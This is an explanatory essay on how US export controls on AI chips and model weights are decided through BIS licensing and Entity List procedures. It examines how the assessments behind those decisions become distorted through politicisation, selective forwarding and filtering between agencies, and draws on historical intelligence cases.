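# Distorted assessments in AI export-control and technology-security policy

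## How export decisions on AI chips and models are made

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, its most closely watched rules have covered the processors used to train and run AI models, the machines that make those processors, and for a time the models themselves. Decisions under these rules usually depend on facts that the person deciding cannot check first hand, such as how many advanced chips a Chinese manufacturer can produce, or whether a buyer in Singapore will keep what it buys. That person instead receives an assessment, which is a statement of fact or probability provided for the decision.

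### What the controls are for

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS from 2022 until January 2025, set out the security case in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, a public conversation at the Washington think tank in his last days in office. He argued that armed forces can use AI for command, targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons, and that future models would help with cyber warfare and biological development. Washington can intervene most readily on chips, since American firms design the best ones. The machines that make chips also need controls, because a country that can buy them can eventually make the chips at home. For models, the worry is that someone will steal or copy the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, therefore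 covered some weights too. BIS never enforced it, and a November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Estevez expected export controls to slow China, not stop it. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, a news magazine, he added that a control is worth having only until Chinese firms can make something as good. On that view, the case for any control depends on an up-to-date estimate of what Chinese firms can make.

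Not everyone in government has accepted the military rationale. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, called it "a nice lie" in an earlier Wire China history of the controls, and said the real contest is over ordinary consumer and business uses of AI. The administration has also used controls to bargain with China. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software to the country, and in July it lifted the restriction after Beijing agreed to resume some sales of rare earths. Officials worried about the Chinese army need to know what a chip would add to its weapons, while those worried about markets need to know who sells the chip's nearest substitute.

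### Four instruments

The broadest instrument is the general rule, which amends the Export Administration Regulations. It specifies the technical properties of the items it covers and the destinations for which exporters need permission. For AI chips, the main property is total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over goods made abroad if their production used American technology. Without this rule, the controls would miss many important chips made in Asia.

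Estevez told The Wire China that his team worked through a checklist before each major rule: what the control should achieve, whether it would succeed, whether BIS could enforce it, what it would cost industry, whether it needed allies, and how the adversary might retaliate. Most of these questions require forecasts. Departments then bargain over the text, and Commerce does not always win. One person told The Wire China that in 2023 Commerce proposed letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China a product "basically equivalent" to one the new rule would ban, and that the other three departments and the White House refused. Sometimes BIS hardly takes part. Its staff did not help draft the 2025 software controls, and its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributed the November 2026 rule to the Treasury and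 the National Security Council.

An export licence is permission for one particular export of a controlled item. The rule that requires a licence also sets the reviewers' starting position. "Case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open, while under a "presumption of denial" reviewers refuse the application unless the applicant can show why it should be approved.

The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. It names foreign parties to which exports need a licence, and BIS usually refuses one. A party can be listed if there is a reasonable belief that it is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Proof of a past offence is not required. In November 2026 BIS listed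 Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The official notice cited a "significant risk" of diversion, the passing of controlled goods to an unauthorised user or country. It did not find that diversion had occurred, as *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) stresses.

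The is-informed letter is the quickest of the four routes. It is a private notice from BIS that a company now needs a licence for specified exports. In August 2022 officials used one to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, some weeks before the public rule of October. BIS does not publish the letters, so outsiders usually learn of one from the company that received it. Estevez declined to discuss recent letters when asked about them at CSIS.

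### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose an American firm wants to sell AI chips to a locally owned data-centre operator in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the export regulations, sets out the procedure. To apply, the firm describes the chips, the intended use and the parties to the deal, and attaches supporting documents. The processing period starts when BIS registers the application.

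BIS has nine days for its initial review. It checks that the applicant has classified the chips correctly, considers how reliable each party is, and looks at any available intelligence. It may ask for more information, return the application because the sale needs no licence, decide the case itself, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each department may review any application, but may waive review of categories that do not interest it. Defense concentrates on items controlled for national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear items, and State on a longer list that includes most of both.

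Within 30 days of the referral, each department recommends approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. A department that doesn't respond in time is treated as having no objection. Time pressure at this stage therefore favours the applicant, because overworked reviewers may miss the deadline.

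*Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), an executive order by President Clinton, sets out what happens when the departments disagree. The case goes first to the Operating Committee, which includes all four departments. They make recommendations but do not vote, and the chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides alone within 14 days. The applicant may make its argument in person at an open session. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal in writing, and the appeal must be signed by an official whom the Senate has confirmed or someone acting in such a post.

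The appeal goes to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank do vote. Commerce again has the chair, and the committee decides by majority within 11 days. The head of a department on the losing side then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which is made up of the department heads and chaired by the Secretary of Commerce. The Board also decides by majority within 11 days. After that, the head of a dissenting department can appeal only to the President, in writing and within five days. If every stage takes the full time allowed, the total is exactly 90 days, the longest the regulation allows before a case must be settled or sent to the President.

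Commerce therefore has the most power over licences at the lowest of the three levels of review, where its appointee decides, and only one vote among four at the higher levels. A department that objects can take a case to a higher level only if a senior official signs an appeal within the week. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Joint Chiefs of Staff have seats at all three levels but no vote. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them also said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, which the review process is meant to resolve.

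A decision can also take longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the buyer abroad, and while a foreign government considers giving assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. In 2025 The Wire China found that approvals had become very slow and tens of thousands of applications were waiting, after BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who work on export-control policy and licences.

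BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. Before denying an application, BIS sends the firm a notice of intent to deny, with reasons as far as secrecy permits. The firm has 20 days to reply, and 45 days to appeal once a denial is final. Chips that have been approved for export may not have shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) describes House committee records that list licences BIS granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all under the heading "Approved, not shipped".

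### Who votes on the Entity List

A different body, the End-User Review Committee, decides on listings under the procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Any member may propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the proposal's circulation unless all members agree to wait. Adding a company requires a majority, while removing one or changing the terms of its entry requires a unanimous vote. A member that loses a vote can appeal through the same levels, starting with the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. If a vote yields no majority by the deadline, the matter moves up a level automatically. A listed company can request removal but cannot appeal a refusal. If the committee prefers to warn an exporter privately, its chair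 prepares an is-informed letter for a Commerce official to sign.

The same committee keeps a list of trusted buyers, called validated end-users, whose voting rules are the reverse of the Entity List's. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, adding a buyer takes a unanimous vote and removing one takes a majority. Both lists therefore make it easier to restrict than to relax. The licence process does not favour restriction in this way, so the effect of a doubt held by Defense alone depends on where Defense raises it. It can keep a company on the Entity List or a buyer off the trusted list unless someone higher up overrules it, but in a licence case the chair of the Operating Committee may decide against it.

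### Where the facts come from

Most of what reviewers know about a proposed sale comes from the seller. BIS relies on what the applicant tells it when granting a licence, and a false statement voids the licence from the day of issue. An exporter knows its own product thoroughly but its customer less well, and it may know nothing about its customer's customers. The government also relies on companies for general technical knowledge. Estevez recalled that he had never made a semiconductor and that hardly anyone on his team had, so he spent much time learning what makes a chip good for AI from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. BIS concluded partly from such conversations that its 2022 threshold was in the wrong place.

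An end-use check is a visit to the buyer to verify the paperwork. An official goes either before BIS issues a licence, to establish that the buyer exists and is reliable, or after shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be. GAO counted 1,509 checks in 2023, and BIS processed 37,943 licence applications that year, which is about four checks for every hundred applications. Estevez put the bureau's force at around 175 agents, and his interviewer at The Wire China counted two enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. A host government can block a visit, and reviewers then take the refusal into account. A visit that finds every server in place still does not show who is renting the computing power remotely, which Estevez considered a more serious gap than smuggling.

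Intelligence reports can cover things that sellers and inspectors don't see, such as a foreign government's plans or a buyer's hidden owners. Estevez relied on them for his view that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips with or without American controls. He also said that the intelligence agencies needed more people working on this sector, and that the agencies would readily agree. Classification limits the use of what they find. GAO reported, for example, that reviewers in other departments lacked ready access to some of the relevant files.

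For models, the government can run its own tests. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can measure how a model performs on chosen tasks if it has access to the model. It can learn little from a score about how the developer built the model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in 2026, Huawei announced that the model had been adapted to its chips, while some reports suggested that DeepSeek had trained it on restricted Nvidia chips. Running the model would not show which account is right.

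Outside analysts have shaped the controls from the start. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, recommended chip controls on China in 2021. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed much of the case for controls before several of them joined the Biden administration. These analysts can trace a supply chain through public records and private contacts, and can publish what they find. But they have no right to see company accounts or classified reports, and some of their figures pass through several people. At the CSIS event, the host, Gregory Allen, estimated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, with only a fifth of the chips usable. He got the estimate from someone who had been talking to people in Huawei's supply chain. It may well be right, but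 an official who repeats it cannot check it.

The last channel is a direct appeal to the president. In 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made his case to President Trump for selling to China. Such meetings let a president hear from people with real technical knowledge and act the same day. But a claim made this way can skip all the stages above. Nobody has to put it in writing or cite a regulation for it, and the departments that might dispute it may not learn of it until the decision is announced.

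### Main decisions, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Rule restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | The Wire China |
| October 2023 | Updated rule also bans Nvidia's A800 and H800, chips designed to fit the 2022 limits | The Wire China |
| December 2024 | Rule limits China's access to high-bandwidth memory and to more chipmaking tools made abroad | The Wire China |
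| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing for AI chips and some model weights | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | Controls imposed on chip-design software for China; lifted in July | The Wire China |
| August 2025 | Ban on selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China reversed for a 15 percent cut | The Wire China |
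| August 2025 | Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix told to obtain individual licences to equip their Chinese subsidiaries | The Wire China |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of Nvidia's H200 to China for a 25 percent cut | Stanciuc |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| 23 November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other companies added to the Entity List | Bot Mutiny |

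## What makes an assessment distorted

A workable definition of distortion is a systematic gap between what reaches the decision-maker and what the evidence held within the system supports. The outcome of an export decision is an unreliable test for distortion, because the decision can turn out badly despite an excellent assessment or well despite a poor one.

"What reaches the decision-maker" includes the impression a sensible reader would take from a document, so a summary can be distorted even if every sentence in it is true. "The evidence held within the system" is whatever the government's staff had at the time, including reports that never left a field office, but not what historians learn later. A gap is "systematic" if some feature of the process would produce it again in similar cases, such as a form with room for only two reports or a chief who punishes bad news. If a typist turns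 84 percent into 48, the resulting gap is accidental.

The definition excludes honest errors. Suppose the contact behind Gregory Allen's estimate of SMIC's chip output had miscounted. An official who passed the figure to the Secretary of Commerce, with a fair warning about its source, would have reported something false without distorting the assessment, because the figure matched the evidence the government had.

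Deception is more complicated, because it matters who deceives whom. A buyer who forges delivery records corrupts the evidence before it enters the system, and reviewers may then accurately report what the forged records say. An official who lies to a superior does create distortion, but distortion can also occur without a lie. Pherson and Pherson quote a definition of politicisation by Jack Davis, a former senior US intelligence officer, that covers both cases. Davis counts an analyst's work as politicised if the analyst deliberately slants it for or against a policy, or if a conspicuous disregard for professional standards has much the same effect without any motive behind it.

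Disagreement about acceptable risk is also different from distortion. Two officials may agree that a buyer has an 84 percent chance of diverting chips and still disagree about the sale, because they weigh lost revenue and the Chinese army's gain differently. Keeping information from the public may be objectionable on other grounds, but secrecy distorts an assessment only when it keeps information from the person deciding or that person's advisers. A leader who hears a sound warning and goes ahead anyway has overruled advice, perhaps recklessly, but the assessment was not distorted.

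### Four reports on one buyer

A small calculation shows how a gap can arise even when every document is genuine. Before any reports come in, officials think a certain buyer is equally likely to divert chips or not. Each field report on such a buyer is alarming with probability 0.8 if the buyer diverts and 0.3 if it does not, and is otherwise reassuring. Four reports arrive, three alarming and one reassuring.

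The prior odds are one to one. Each alarming report multiplies the odds of diversion by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and each reassuring report multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The full file of three alarming reports and one reassuring report gives odds of 2.67³ × 0.29, about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84 percent. Suppose an intermediate office forwards one report of each kind, perhaps believing this is balanced. A reader who thinks these two reports are the whole file gets odds of 2.67 × 0.29, about 0.76 to 1, or 43 percent. If the rule is to refuse a licence when the probability of diversion is above 60 percent, this reader approves a licence that the full file would have led them to refuse.

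Suppose next that the reader knows the office sends one report of each kind from any file of four that contains both. The pair now shows only that the four reports were not unanimous. The chance of a mixed file is 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or 0.589, if the buyer diverts, and 1 − 0.3⁴ − 0.7⁴, or 0.752, if it does not. The reader's estimate of the probability that the buyer diverts becomes 0.589/(0.589 + 0.752), about 44 percent. This is close to the previous estimate, but the reader can now work out what the missing reports might contain.

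| Alarming reports in a mixed file of four | Chance of diversion on the full file | Share of mixed files |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 33% |
| Two | 37% | 31% |
| Three | 84% | 36% |

The full file would justify refusal in more than a third of such cases, and a reader who knows this has good reason to ask for the count before signing. The 44 and 84 percent figures still differ, but the difference no longer misleads anyone.

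A reader can correct completely for some forwarding rules. If the office forwards every reassuring report but at most one alarming one, a reader who receives two reports and knows that four came in can conclude that the other two are alarming. The same two reports now support an estimate of 84 percent.

The balancing rule makes dangerous buyers look safer and safe buyers look more dangerous, so it has no built-in preference for approval. With the line for refusal at 60 percent, every decision it changes becomes an approval. With the line at 40 percent, every decision it changes becomes a refusal, because a buyer whose full file supports only 6 percent is also assessed at 43 percent. A gap can therefore be systematic without always favouring the same policy.

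The arithmetic assumes that the reports are independent. If all three alarming reports repeat the same informant, they should count as one, and the full file supports only 43 percent. An official who cut the three to one would then have improved the file. Whether a cut distorts the assessment depends on how much the evidence was worth, which takes judgement and can't be settled by counting documents.

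### Politicisation

The best-studied cause of distortion is politicisation, which means slanting an analysis, or choosing among analyses, to support a policy already preferred. The literature on it comes from the study of intelligence agencies. The American Interest (2007), reviewing *Enemies of Intelligence* by the political scientist Richard Betts, called politicisation "a fighting word". Joshua Rovner, who wrote *Fixing the Facts* (2011), objects in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* that people use the term constantly without defining it. Some apply it wherever intelligence and policy overlap, while others dismiss it because some overlap is unavoidable.

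Betts accepts that politics properly affects which questions analysts answer, but not what their answers are. His reason is that an analysis is of no use to a president if it ignores the choices the president faces. The official American standard is similar. ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires that assessments be neither "distorted by, nor shaped for" the advocacy of a policy viewpoint. ODNI says the Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023, and Zulauf notes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that analytic integrity is also a statutory duty. But these rules apply to intelligence agencies, and BIS is not one, so its licensing officers have no equivalent directive to follow when they estimate the risk of diversion.

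Direct pressure is the crudest form of politicisation. In 1969 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, deleted from an estimate the judgement that the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to seek the ability to win a nuclear war with a first strike. An aide to the Secretary of Defense had told him that it contradicted the Secretary's public position. The State Department restored the judgement as a footnote. Few such cases are as clear, because both versions of the text are known, as is the aide's conversation with Helms.

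A leader can quietly distort an assessment through selection, without altering what any analyst wrote. The leader can pick the one study among five that suits the policy, or appoint analysts whose views are already known, and every analyst may still write in good faith.

Analysts may also anticipate what their superiors want without being told, which leaves no order for investigators to find. In 2015 about 50 analysts at US Central Command complained that senior officials had changed their assessments of the Islamic State. War on the Rocks attributed the apparent pressure to the command's own intelligence hierarchy, not to direct influence from policymakers. A task force of House Republicans later found that the command's reports had been more optimistic than the facts warranted, but the Pentagon's inspector general did not substantiate the most serious charge, that anyone had falsified intelligence.

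Analysts can also distort an assessment because they expect a government to use it for policies they oppose. Barry Zulauf, then the intelligence agencies' ombudsman for analysis, reported in January 2021 that some China specialists had hesitated to call Chinese actions election interference, in part because they did not want the administration to use their work to support policies they disliked.

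Rovner argues that leaders bend intelligence assessments after committing themselves in public to a disputed policy, when they need the agencies' authority against critics at home. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *How does intelligence become politicized?*, American agencies are an especially tempting target because members of Congress get their own briefings and can compare them with the president's policy. The political scientist Robert Jervis added a psychological reason, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*: presidents have to sleep at night, so they want a world in which one option is plainly best. Even good news may annoy them if it undercuts their policy. For example, the CIA once told Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, which removed a main reason for fighting there.

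Jervis also proposed a test for politicisation. If politics explains what agencies conclude, their conclusions should converge on what the administration prefers. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes Jervis applying this test to Iraq before the 2003 invasion. White House pressure on the CIA concerned links between Saddam Hussein and terrorism, and the agency never accepted the administration's view of them. Jervis inferred that the CIA's mistaken findings on weapons had causes other than politics. Replying in The New York Review of Books, Thomas Powers noted that Jervis had conceded there was politicisation "late in the day", and argued that this is when it matters.

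The documents are consistent with both views. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared the estimates over time and concluded that the shift in October 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Rovner objects that the official inquiries looked only for direct pressure, which makes their failure to find politicisation less informative than it sounds. Jervis's test also has limits. An agency may resist pressure on one subject and yield on another, and agencies and leaders may agree simply because they have read the same evidence.

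### Threats inflated and threats played down

The older cases show that a danger can be exaggerated as easily as it can be minimised. People who suspect politicisation in export policy often think of dangers played down for the sake of sales.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts projected that it could field hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the resulting "missile gap". In September 1961, American intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. Several faults had contributed to the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production to deceive outsiders. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, which left analysts honestly uncertain. The analysts also estimated what Soviet factories could produce, which readers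 easily mistook for what the factories would produce. President Eisenhower had reassuring photographs that he would not publish, but this secrecy affected what voters knew, not what he knew.

In the armed services' separate estimates, the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This pattern is good evidence of systematic bias, since random errors would not line up with each service's budget interests.

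Team B is an example of an assessment distorted by the selection of its members. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, as director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders review the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces and write their own conclusions. The members of the panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, were chosen because they took a darker view than the agencies did, and there was no panel of optimists to balance them. The Pipes panel concluded that the official estimates had badly understated Soviet ambitions. It had no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a certain kind of antisubmarine detection system, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that.

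Rovner counts the Ford administration's handling of Soviet estimates, like Nixon's before it, as politicisation. The panel's defenders have a serious reply, because official forecasts in the 1960s had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces. Pipes also argued that CIA analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet generals thought about nuclear war as Americans did. If he was right, the ordinary estimates were already distorted, and an outside challenge was a reasonable way to look for the distortion. That would justify recruiting sceptics, but not hearing from only one kind of sceptic or reading a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

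It can be hard to tell which policy an exaggeration about AI chips favours. A high estimate of Chinese chip production may support tighter controls, because it suggests the rival is dangerous, or looser ones, because it suggests the controls are pointless. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about assessments of Huawei that had reportedly been used to justify selling chips to China.

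### Hard cases

Selective presentation of true facts is distortion when the reader does not know how the facts were selected and the missing ones would have changed the reader's estimate. A one-page summary of a 300-page file leaves out nearly everything, but it is sound if someone who read only the summary would give roughly the same probability as someone who read the file. The two forwarded reports are accurate, but they fail this test badly.

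Agencies that apply different standards can disagree without either distorting its assessment. Rovner suggested in SMU's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that this might explain the quarrel over Central Command. If the command judged the air campaign by the number of fighters killed, and analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency judged it by territory retaken and political progress, both could have been sincere. The same could happen with a licence. Commerce might call a buyer acceptable at any risk below 90 percent and Defense only below 60, while both put the risk at 84. If each reported only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", a Secretary would naturally think they disagreed about the buyer, when they disagreed only about policy. Reporting the risk estimate and the threshold separately would prevent this confusion.

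An assessment can be distorted even when it leads to a good decision. If the chance that the buyer will divert the chips is 84 percent, there is a 16 percent chance that the buyer is honest. If the shortened file leads to approval and the chips stay where they should, the exporter has made a legitimate sale and no one has been harmed. The assessment was still distorted. If the same office applied the same rule to a hundred files like this one, it would approve about 84 buyers who divert.

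### Whether "distorted" is only the losing side's word

People in Washington mostly allege distortion when they dislike a decision. The officials who lost the argument over H200 chips, for example, have every reason to say that the winners had bad information. Someone could therefore object that this analysis only makes a complaint sound more serious than it is.

A charge of distortion still has content. The definition does not refer to the merits of the decision. To prove the charge, a critic has to identify the evidence officials held, show what it supported, show that decision-makers received something materially different, and trace the difference to a feature of the process. An opponent of the H200 approval and an opponent of the AI Diffusion Rule would need the same kinds of proof. A person can also find distortion behind a decision and still think the decision was correct. A supporter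 of higher defence spending might take this view of Team B.

A stronger form of the objection is that whoever sets the "correct" baseline figure may build in a policy preference, since competent analysts can read the same file and disagree about what it supports. The example avoided this problem only by stipulating the probabilities. In real cases, anyone can at most establish a range of defensible readings, and a gap counts as distortion only if the assessment delivered falls outside that range or hides how wide it is. Small differences will therefore go undetected. And because much of the evidence on chips and buyers is classified or commercially confidential, outsiders will often be unable to prove a charge of distortion, whichever side makes it.

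### How much evidence there is for AI export policy

Direct evidence of politicised analysis, like the 1969 deletion, would be a draft that changed after a conversation, an analyst's testimony about being pressured, or an inspector general's finding. As of early December 2026, no such evidence about American controls on AI chips or models appears to have become public. The available evidence concerns decisions and personnel.

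Jeffrey Kessler's reported pressure on BIS staff over H200 licences illustrates the difference between overruling an assessment and distorting it. Approving exports over other departments' objections is overruling, and possibly improper, but the objections had evidently reached him, and Stanciuc mentions no claim by the unnamed sources that anyone rewrote an estimate. Caputo and Curi (2026), drawing on six unnamed senior sources, report in *Scoop* that a highly classified warning connected with Megaspeed reached the president in May 2026, and that action then stalled for months. The Commerce Department denied part of their story. If the story is accurate, intelligence officers delivered a warning that went against a policy of selling more chips, which by Jervis's test is some evidence that they had not been tailoring their work.

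The removals from the National Security Council (NSC) in 2025 are more suggestive. The council's White House staff collects and reconciles the departments' views before a question reaches the president. Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, describes three waves of departures. On 22 January the White House sent home 160 officials on loan from other agencies. In early April it dismissed several senior directors, including David Feith, who was responsible for technology and national security. On 1 May it removed the national security adviser and his deputy, along with dozens of staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported later that month that a restructuring would cut the staff of 350 by about half, and Curlee counts fewer than 50 policy experts by June. Curlee knew the system at first hand, having been the council's acting senior director for intelligence programmes at the end of the Biden administration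 and in the first days of Trump's second term, but she also has a grievance, because she lost her job in the April dismissals.

The explanations reported here for the April dismissals conflict, and none is about chips. The dismissals became public a day after Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, met President Trump and named staff members she considered disloyal. Trump denied that she was involved. CBS News' *Trump National Security Council staffers purged, U.S. officials say* reported him as saying that he would always let go of people "we don't like", people who could not do the job and people who might be loyal to someone else. Sources in Nukta's *Several White House national security officials fired, sources say*, a Reuters report, variously cited vetting problems, leaks to the press and views that Trump's allies found too interventionist. Two sources in KSL's *White House national security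 officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge*, also from Reuters, said that some of the dismissals came before the meeting with Loomer.

The effect on chip policy could still have been large. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that council members had wanted tighter limits on chip exports, and that after Feith left, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took a central part in negotiations over chips for the United Arab Emirates. Replacing a sceptic with an enthusiast changes which analyses a president hears, and would be quiet selection if done for that purpose. Curlee describes a further danger that does not depend on intent. Without staff to force the departments to confront one another's views, "the president's decision space shrinks without him knowing it". He is then like a reader who receives two reports and takes them for the whole file.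 Curlee also thinks career officials have learned what happens to those who speak up. If that is true of people who work on export controls, they may now be anticipating what is wanted, though none has yet said so publicly.

The administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China later in April, after Feith had left, and reversed itself only in July, so the timing does not fit a simple story of purge followed by relaxation. The departures also extended beyond the White House. Lawfare discusses a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the administration had pushed out two key officials in the BIS office that deals with information and communications technology, but a forced departure is not evidence of what happened to anyone's analysis.

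In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) accuses the administration of "policy and enforcement drift" and lists reversals on chip sales, too few additions to the Entity List, neglected loopholes and a weak response to smuggling. He favours strict controls and could have alleged that someone had doctored the assessments behind these choices, but his list of failures does not include that charge.

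## Filtering inside and between agencies

Filtering is the selection, delay or simplification of information as it passes from one person or office to the next. People often do it only because they are short of time, but it can change an assessment a great deal between a field officer and a cabinet secretary, even if no one falsifies anything.

### How doubts drop out

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described a common form of filtering that they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on only the conclusion. Suppose an analyst estimates that a foreign company can make between 200,000 and 600,000 AI chips a year, depending mostly on how many chips on each wafer work. The analyst's superior writes "about 400,000" in a memo. The next office multiplies this by the performance of each chip and reports the total to one decimal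 place. At 200,000 chips the company might be unable to supply its own market, while at 600,000 it might have some to export, so the range mattered more to policy than the midpoint. Officials further up cannot recover the range because the memo doesn't mention it.

March and Simon thought that uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their conclusions without the underlying evidence, gives influence to whoever does it. Readers who cannot examine the evidence can judge the conclusions by little more than their confidence in the writer and whether the figures are consistent.

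The economist Gordon Tullock, a former American diplomat, considered how repeated handovers affect information in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs developed the argument in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). If each of five levels passes on 80 percent of what it receives, about 33 percent (0.8⁵) reaches the top. In Downs's example, six officials each screen out half of the material, and less than 2 percent survives. He also thought that officials favour information that makes them look good, so what survives is not a fair sample.

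The simple calculation assumes that every piece of information is equally likely to survive, but caveats are probably cut more often than conclusions. If each of five levels keeps a conclusion 95 percent of the time and its caveat 60 percent of the time, the conclusion reaches the top 77 percent of the time and the caveat only 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that each level cuts something new. If all five levels drop the same material, such as everything after the first page, only the first level removes anything, and 80 percent still reaches the top. The figure of one third is therefore only an illustration, and no one appears to have measured the loss in export licensing.

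### What reviewers in other departments could not see

The best evidence on filtering between agencies comes from GAO's 2025 review of BIS. Between February 2024 and June 2025, the auditors interviewed officials at BIS and at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, read the agencies' procedures, and compared their practice with federal standards for internal control. They did not re-examine a sample of licences, so the review shows what information was hard for licence reviewers to get, but not how many decisions it would have changed.

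The agencies' computer systems contribute to the problem. BIS processes applications on an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified Defense Department system. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials said they did not always know that BIS had a report on a buyer, so they might not know to look for one. Unlike a reviewer who asks for a file and is refused, they might not realize that anything is missing.

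To get around this, some reviewers recommended denying an application in order to start a formal dispute, because BIS circulates more information before dispute meetings. This takes extra time and makes the recommendations harder to interpret. A reviewer might have recommended denial because the buyer was dangerous or only to get more information, so anyone who measured a department's concern by counting these recommendations would have overestimated it.

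The auditors also looked at licence conditions, the restrictions that reviewers attach to an approval. Defense officials identified seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had not consulted the other departments, and Defense staff discovered the removals only when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new cases.

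BIS replied that it had ultimately imposed conditions on two of the seven licences. It said the conditions for the other five were redundant or inconsistent with standard licensing provisions, which it had explained in a 2014 memorandum. Three of these licences had conditions that repeated assurances from the exporter, and two had conditions on items or uses that were not part of the transaction. Defense officials replied that the leaders of both agencies had agreed the memorandum did not let BIS remove conditions on its own.

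If BIS described the conditions correctly, removing them may have barely changed what the exporters had to do. It still removed information, because later reviewers can see from a condition what worried earlier ones. BIS agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the dispute process, but it is unclear whether this would have helped in the seven cases, where that process had already produced an agreement.

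GAO recommended that Commerce plan its workforce over the long term, give the other departments access to all relevant information on each application, consult them before changing conditions, and agree with them on written guidance about conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists all four as open.

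### Classified reports and confidential applications

Classification can separate the people who understand a technology from those who know about its buyer. Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that BIS receives intelligence through one-off emails, calls and briefing books, often late and in fragments, and that it needs more secure rooms and classified workstations. An engineer at BIS might notice that an order is too large for the buyer's stated business but never see the intelligence report that names the buyer's hidden owner.

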